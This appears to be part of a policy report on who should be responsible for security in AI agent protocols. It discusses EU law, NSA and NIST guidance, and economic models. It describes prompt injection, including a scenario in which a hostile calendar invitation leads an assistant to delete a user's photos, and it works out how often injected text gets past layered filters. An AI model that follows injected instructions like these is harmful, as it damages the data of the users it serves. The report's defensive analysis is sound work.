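A host has information that a browser usually lacks, because the user has told it in words what to do. If the user asked only for a meeting with Dana, the host has grounds to question an email to anyone else. The host has to interpret the request and will sometimes be wrong, but the permissions in an extension's manifest give a browser no basis for making that judgement.

### What vendor control costs

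In August 2026, Google removed GoFullPage, a screenshot extension with more than 11 million users, from its store. The developer said the cause was a copyright issue and called the removal an overreach, according to Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026). Nothing in the reports pointed to malware, and Google was working with the developer to restore the extension. Chrome still disabled it for some users within days, although Google says its process gives developers several weeks. Brave, another company's browser built on the same code, warned its users that the extension might be unsafe, so Google's decision also affected people who had not chosen Google's browser.

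Smaller developers are less likely to get a quick answer. Digital Trends reported, quoting complaints from 2020, that hundreds of developers had received rejections they could not understand and spent days trying to reach a person at Google. In malware cases, Google withholds the details so that attackers cannot learn from them. If Google wrongly classes a developer as malicious, the developer can appeal but does not know exactly what to dispute.

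Stricter review would catch more malware, but probably more honest extensions too. Simeon told a worried developer that Google would not remove an extension just because it could be abused. The extension they were discussing had gone from fewer than 10,000 installations to 200,000 in one night, which Simeon considered more suspicious than its code. This policy leaves users exposed for longer, but without it Google could remove almost any useful extension, since nearly all could be abused.

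Publishers who dislike Google's terms have few good alternatives. Cyberhaven decided to host its own extension so that it could control updates and check the extension's integrity. This is possible for a company that already has software on its customers' machines, but it is unrealistic for most developers because, as Heule noted, Chrome makes it difficult to install extensions from outside Google's store.

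Users who wanted to keep the older version of uBlock could switch from Chrome to Firefox. *Privacy vs. Profit* tested both versions on Firefox in early 2025, when Google was already phasing out the older kind of extension in Chrome. But Chrome had about 66% of the desktop market in Hsu and colleagues' data, so a developer whom Google excludes loses most potential users. The new W3C group can't help that developer, because its charter puts extension stores out of scope.

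## Legal duties and economic arguments for choosing an owner

A company that sells an AI agent has legal duties regardless of what the protocol's specification leaves undefined. Two European Union laws specify who must secure software and who must pay when it causes harm. In the United States, the NSA and NIST have so far given only advice on agent protocols. Where no law assigns a duty, three older arguments from engineering and economics can help choose an owner.

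### Who has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, defined as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A vendor that gives its assistant away can still be a manufacturer if it makes money from it another way, such as by selling other services through the app.

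An open-source steward is an organization, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable. According to the act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, some foundations are stewards, so the foundation that hosts MCP and its SDKs is probably one. The European Union's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), Article 24 of the act, requires a steward to document a policy that encourages developing software securely and handling vulnerabilities effectively. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules.

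The duties of a component's maker, such as the developer of a code library, depend on whether the maker monetises the component. A firm that sells a library is its manufacturer. A developer who publishes a free open-source library for others to build on has no manufacturer's duties unless the developer monetises it. Donations of money or code from large companies do not by themselves make the library commercial. People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties, and a site that merely hosts packages does not count as supplying them.

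To make up for these exemptions, the manufacturer of the finished product must exercise due diligence on every component, including free ones, for instance by checking the component's update history, looking it up in vulnerability databases or running extra security tests. If it finds a vulnerability in an open-source SDK, it should tell the maintainers, fix the problem and, where applicable, share the fix with them.

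Responsibility for remote servers is harder to assign. The European Union's product rules count remote processing as part of a product only when the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed, and the product needs it to work. A calendar server that another company developed and runs is therefore not part of the assistant that uses it. A separate EU directive on network security covers cloud providers of medium size and above, so a small company that runs an MCP server may have no security duties under either law.

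### Which of its duties apply now

The act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. According to *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, the first duties apply from September 2026 and the act applies in full from December 2027.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty covers products that were already on sale. The act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include any weakness that an attacker can exploit, so it would be risky for a vendor not to report one on the grounds that its software was working as designed, as several vendors told OX Security. The reporting rules extend to stewards only through Article 24, which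 on a literal reading does not apply until December 2027.

The security requirements themselves apply from 11 December 2027. Products will need a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access, and must record relevant internal activity unless the user opts out. Each manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to decide how these requirements apply. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

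These requirements go further than MCP on logging, which the protocol only recommends, but they contain no specific rule on approval prompts or on how much authority an agent may delegate. A regulator could argue that an assistant that deletes files without asking does not have a secure default configuration, but the vendor could reply that a sandbox makes the prompt unnecessary. Technical standards or court decisions will have to settle such disputes.

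### Liability when an agent causes harm

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product, including software, without proving that its maker was careless. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news item, notes that a recital in the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

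The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither covered products released on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Member states must bring the national laws that give effect to the directive into force by 9 December. It is less clear which rules cover an assistant that was first released in 2025 and has changed every week since.

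Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property and data used only for work. A person may therefore have a claim if an assistant deletes their private photos, but probably not if it forwards their private emails to a stranger, because a leak neither destroys nor corrupts the data. The victim of a leak would have to use data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

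A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will connect to it, which matters for MCP hosts because they are designed to connect to other people's servers. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could expose the makers of gateways and scanners to liability.

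### One commercial agent under both laws

Suppose a French company sells a laptop assistant to consumers. The company released the assistant in January 2027 and built it on an open-source SDK that a non-profit foundation maintains. In March, a hostile calendar invitation leads the assistant to delete a customer's family photos. The SDK passes on the invitation's text unchanged, and the host never asks the customer for approval.

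| Party | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells the assistant | Manufacturer | Liable if the assistant is defective, even if the fault is in the SDK |
| Foundation that maintains the SDK | Probably a steward | Exempt, if it supplies the SDK outside any commercial activity |
| Volunteer who contributed to the SDK | No duties | Exempt on the same condition |
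| Firm that sold the company a library | Manufacturer of the library | Also liable if the library was defective and made the assistant defective |
| Company that runs the calendar server | Outside the assistant's boundary | Possibly liable, if the seller approved the connection and the server was defective |

The customer has to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss. Under the European Union's rules, the company cannot reduce its liability by blaming the attacker or exclude it in its terms of use. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product, but researchers and vendors have written about prompt injection for years. If the host had asked for approval and the customer had clicked "allow", a court could reduce the payment because of the customer's own fault, so approval prompts could protect vendors as well as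 users, even if few users read them.

Once a claim is plausible, the company has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company may therefore decide that it is safer not to keep logs, because it would then have no logs to disclose. The court can still presume a defect if the customer faces excessive technical difficulty and shows that a defect is likely. From December 2027, the logging requirement in the Cyber Resilience Act should weaken the incentive to avoid keeping logs.

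That requirement will not automatically cover this assistant, because the company released it 11 months before the requirement takes effect. It would apply if the company later modified the assistant substantially, which could include adding a major new feature. Until then, the company must report exploited vulnerabilities and pay for harm, but the act does not require it to build the assistant securely. Once the security requirements apply to a product, violating them could also help victims claim compensation, because a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.

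If the company pays, it cannot use the directive to recover the money from the foundation. It could recover a share from the firm that sold it the library, unless that firm was small and their contract waived the claim. That firm could escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the assistant's design. Most of the cost therefore stays with the company that chose the SDK and sold the product.

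### What the NSA and NIST advise

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 addresses organizations that use MCP in production or for sensitive work, including the US defence department and its contractors. Some of its advice is for developers of clients and servers. It makes nine recommendations:

- Choose MCP projects that somebody still maintains.
- Keep tools that handle public data apart from those that handle sensitive data, and filter outgoing connections.
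- Check the inputs to every tool call.
- Run tools in a sandbox with the fewest permissions they need.
- Sign messages and give them an expiry time.
- Inspect each tool's output before passing it on.
- Log every call, with its inputs and the identities involved.
- Keep an inventory of servers and patch known vulnerabilities.
- Scan the organization's own network for open or unauthorised MCP servers.

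An operator can do most of this without anyone's cooperation, but a signature protects nobody until the recipient checks it, as with signed routes in BGP. The NSA suggests putting many of the controls in proxies and firewalls but warns that proxies designed for MCP are still immature. It also says that secure defaults will need clearer protocol specifications, yet none of the nine recommendations is addressed to the people who write those specifications.

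NIST's work is at an earlier stage. It began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February, promising voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols and research on agent identity. In a related concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies how they identify agents and whether they see support for MCP. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The resulting demonstration project was still being planned in November.

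NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post, shows most clearly where that project is heading. It recommends that every agent have its own credentials, tied to the person or system it works for, instead of borrowing a user's password. It points to draft standards that would carry authorization through a chain of agents and narrow it at each step, which is close to the subset rule that A2A lacks. It also warns that frequent requests cause approval fatigue. A follow-up post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), covers design principles.

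According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, however, the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might. A company whose own agents work together will therefore get help from NIST sooner than one that faces the hardest case, in which a stranger's agent sends it a task over A2A.

A draft NIST classification of attacks on agents is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA ask developers to notify the government when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. (These agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) The practices are voluntary, and their definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so a successful prompt injection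 would not count.

| Source of the duty | Binding? | On whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Yes | Manufacturers | 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national law | Mainly manufacturers and commercial component makers | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, security requirements | Yes | Manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
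| Cyber Resilience Act, stewardship | Yes, but without fines | Open-source stewards | 11 December 2027 |
| NSA guidance on MCP | No | Organizations that use MCP, and some developers | May 2026 |
| NIST's agent standards work | No | Anyone who chooses to follow it | In progress |

A customer can make the advice binding by writing it into a contract. The Cyber Resilience Act explicitly allows buyers to demand more security than the law requires.

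### The end-to-end argument

The laws make sellers responsible for their products, but they don't determine where in the system a check belongs. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) addressed that question for computer networks in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that a network cannot completely perform a function on its own if doing so requires knowledge that only the applications at its two ends have. A partial version inside the network may still be useful for improving performance.

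Saltzer and colleagues' main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check every packet, but a faulty disk or a program that copies the file badly may still corrupt it. The receiving computer therefore still has to compare the stored file with the original. They also describe a network at MIT that checked packets on each link between machines. One machine sometimes swapped bytes while moving data through its own memory, where no link check applied. Programmers who had trusted the network had to repair damaged source code by hand from old printouts.

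User consent fits this argument well, because only the host has access to what the user saw and clicked. Sanitizing text at the server resembles the packet check. It may remove crude attacks, but server developers know too little about the model to catch the rest, so the host has to check the text again.

The main objection to the end-to-end argument is that the party at the end may be unable or unwilling to do the job. Blumenthal and Clark, who helped write the original argument, raised this objection in *Rethinking the Design of the Internet* (2001). The early internet connected people who mostly trusted one another and knew how to look after their machines. Later users often did neither, which strengthened the case for firewalls and other protection inside the network. Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined had no approval step, so they had the necessary knowledge but were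 not using it. The end-to-end argument is also less useful for a chain of A2A agents, because neither the user's host nor the last agent knows what happened in between.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Some accidents cost less than preventing them would, so the law should not aim to prevent them all. It can reduce the combined cost by making the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for it. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without being told which precautions those are.

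The SDK maintainers may be the cheapest avoiders of harm from the commands that start local MCP servers, because they control the default. For approval prompts, the cheapest avoider is probably the host vendor, since each user would otherwise have to inspect every call alone.

EU law follows the second of these conclusions but not the first. It exempts non-commercial SDK maintainers from liability, even where they could prevent the harm most cheaply. The exemption is reasonable because volunteers who faced claims from millions of strangers would probably stop publishing code. The vendor still bears the cost of a weak SDK, so it has a reason to fund or contribute improvements.

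When nobody can tell who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi suggested putting the cost on the party that can most easily pay others to take precautions. A host vendor can negotiate with server authors and fund an SDK, whereas Dana, whose emails are in somebody else's mailbox, cannot negotiate with the vendor or the server authors.

Many accidents have no single cheapest avoider, which is a serious problem for the theory. An approval prompt, for example, works only if the vendor displays it clearly and the user reads it. If the vendor pays for every loss, users have less reason to read, and if users pay, vendors have less reason to write a clear prompt. Letting courts reduce compensation for a customer's own fault partly solves this problem. The theory also needs figures that nobody has, such as how much harm one more approval prompt would prevent.

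### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models what happens when several parties share responsibility for a system's reliability and each considers only its own costs and benefits. Reliability depends on everyone's effort in one of three ways. In the table, a party's ratio is its benefit from a reliable system divided by its cost of effort.

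| Case | Reliability depends on | Who sets the level | Possible example in agent protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | The party with the highest ratio, while the others contribute nothing | Looking for bugs in a shared SDK |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | The party with the lowest ratio | Several servers, any of which can pass on hostile text |
| Best shot | The highest effort | Usually the party with the highest ratio | One good check that every call has to pass |

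Varian found that adding parties tends to make a system more reliable when reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. A user who connects a tenth server to an assistant faces the weakest-link case if safety depends on the servers alone. Giving the duty to the host can bring the system closer to the "best shot" case, where reliability depends on whichever party makes the most effort, but only if every call passes through the host and the host carries out the duty.

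Varian's model assumes that all parties share the same level of reliability, but real attacks do not always affect everyone. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) added a case in which the attacker hits only the least protected target. In that case, a vendor needs only to be safer than its rivals, and it may still be far from safe. Varian's three cases are also harder to tell apart in a product than in theory. For example, whether server filters are a weakest link depends on whether the host has its own check.

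### Five servers or one host

A calculation with assumed figures shows how much the choice of owner can matter. Suppose an assistant uses five servers in one session and an attacker has placed hostile text in the data of all five. Each server removes the text from its output with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All five succeed with probability `0.9^5 = 0.59`, so hostile text reaches the model in 41% of sessions. If the host instead runs a single check that works in 95% of sessions, hostile text reaches the model in 5%.

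| Arrangement | Sessions with no hostile text reaching the model |
|---|---|
| Five servers, each 90% reliable, independent | 59% |
| Five servers, each 90% reliable, which all succeed or fail together | 90% |
| Five servers, each 99% reliable, independent | 95% |
| One host check, 95% reliable for the whole session | 95% |
| One host check, 95% reliable for each of the five texts, independent | 77% |
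| Hosts of which 60% run the 95% check and the rest run none | 57% on average |
| Independent server filters and a 95% host check for the whole session | 98% |

The servers' result depends heavily on how often their filters fail together. If all five authors use the same filter from an SDK, the filters will tend to miss the same sentences, so their failures will fall in the same sessions. The figure rises to 90% if the failures always coincide and falls to 50% if they never do. Servers with 90% filters don't match the host in either case. However, a sentence that gets past a shared filter once will work against every product that uses that filter.

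A host check does worse than five independent servers if it works in fewer than 59% of sessions. For example, if only 60% of hosts ran the 95% check, users would on average be slightly worse off than with the five servers. Most of the clients that Huang and colleagues tested did not check tool descriptions at all.

The starting figures also favour the host because they assume that its check works for a whole session and that an attacker can reach every server. A filter that is right 95% of the time on each text will catch all five in only 77% of sessions. If the hostile text is in a single calendar invitation, the comparison is between 90% and 95%. Real filters may well be worse than any of these numbers, or may catch nearly everything only by flagging many harmless texts, as the word classifier for skills did.

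Using both layers raises the result to 98% if they fail independently. If the host's filter misses only texts that the servers' filters also miss, the servers' filters add nothing to the host's 95%. A host vendor therefore gains more from adding a different kind of check than from repeating the servers' filter. For example, it could block outgoing requests once private mail has entered the session.
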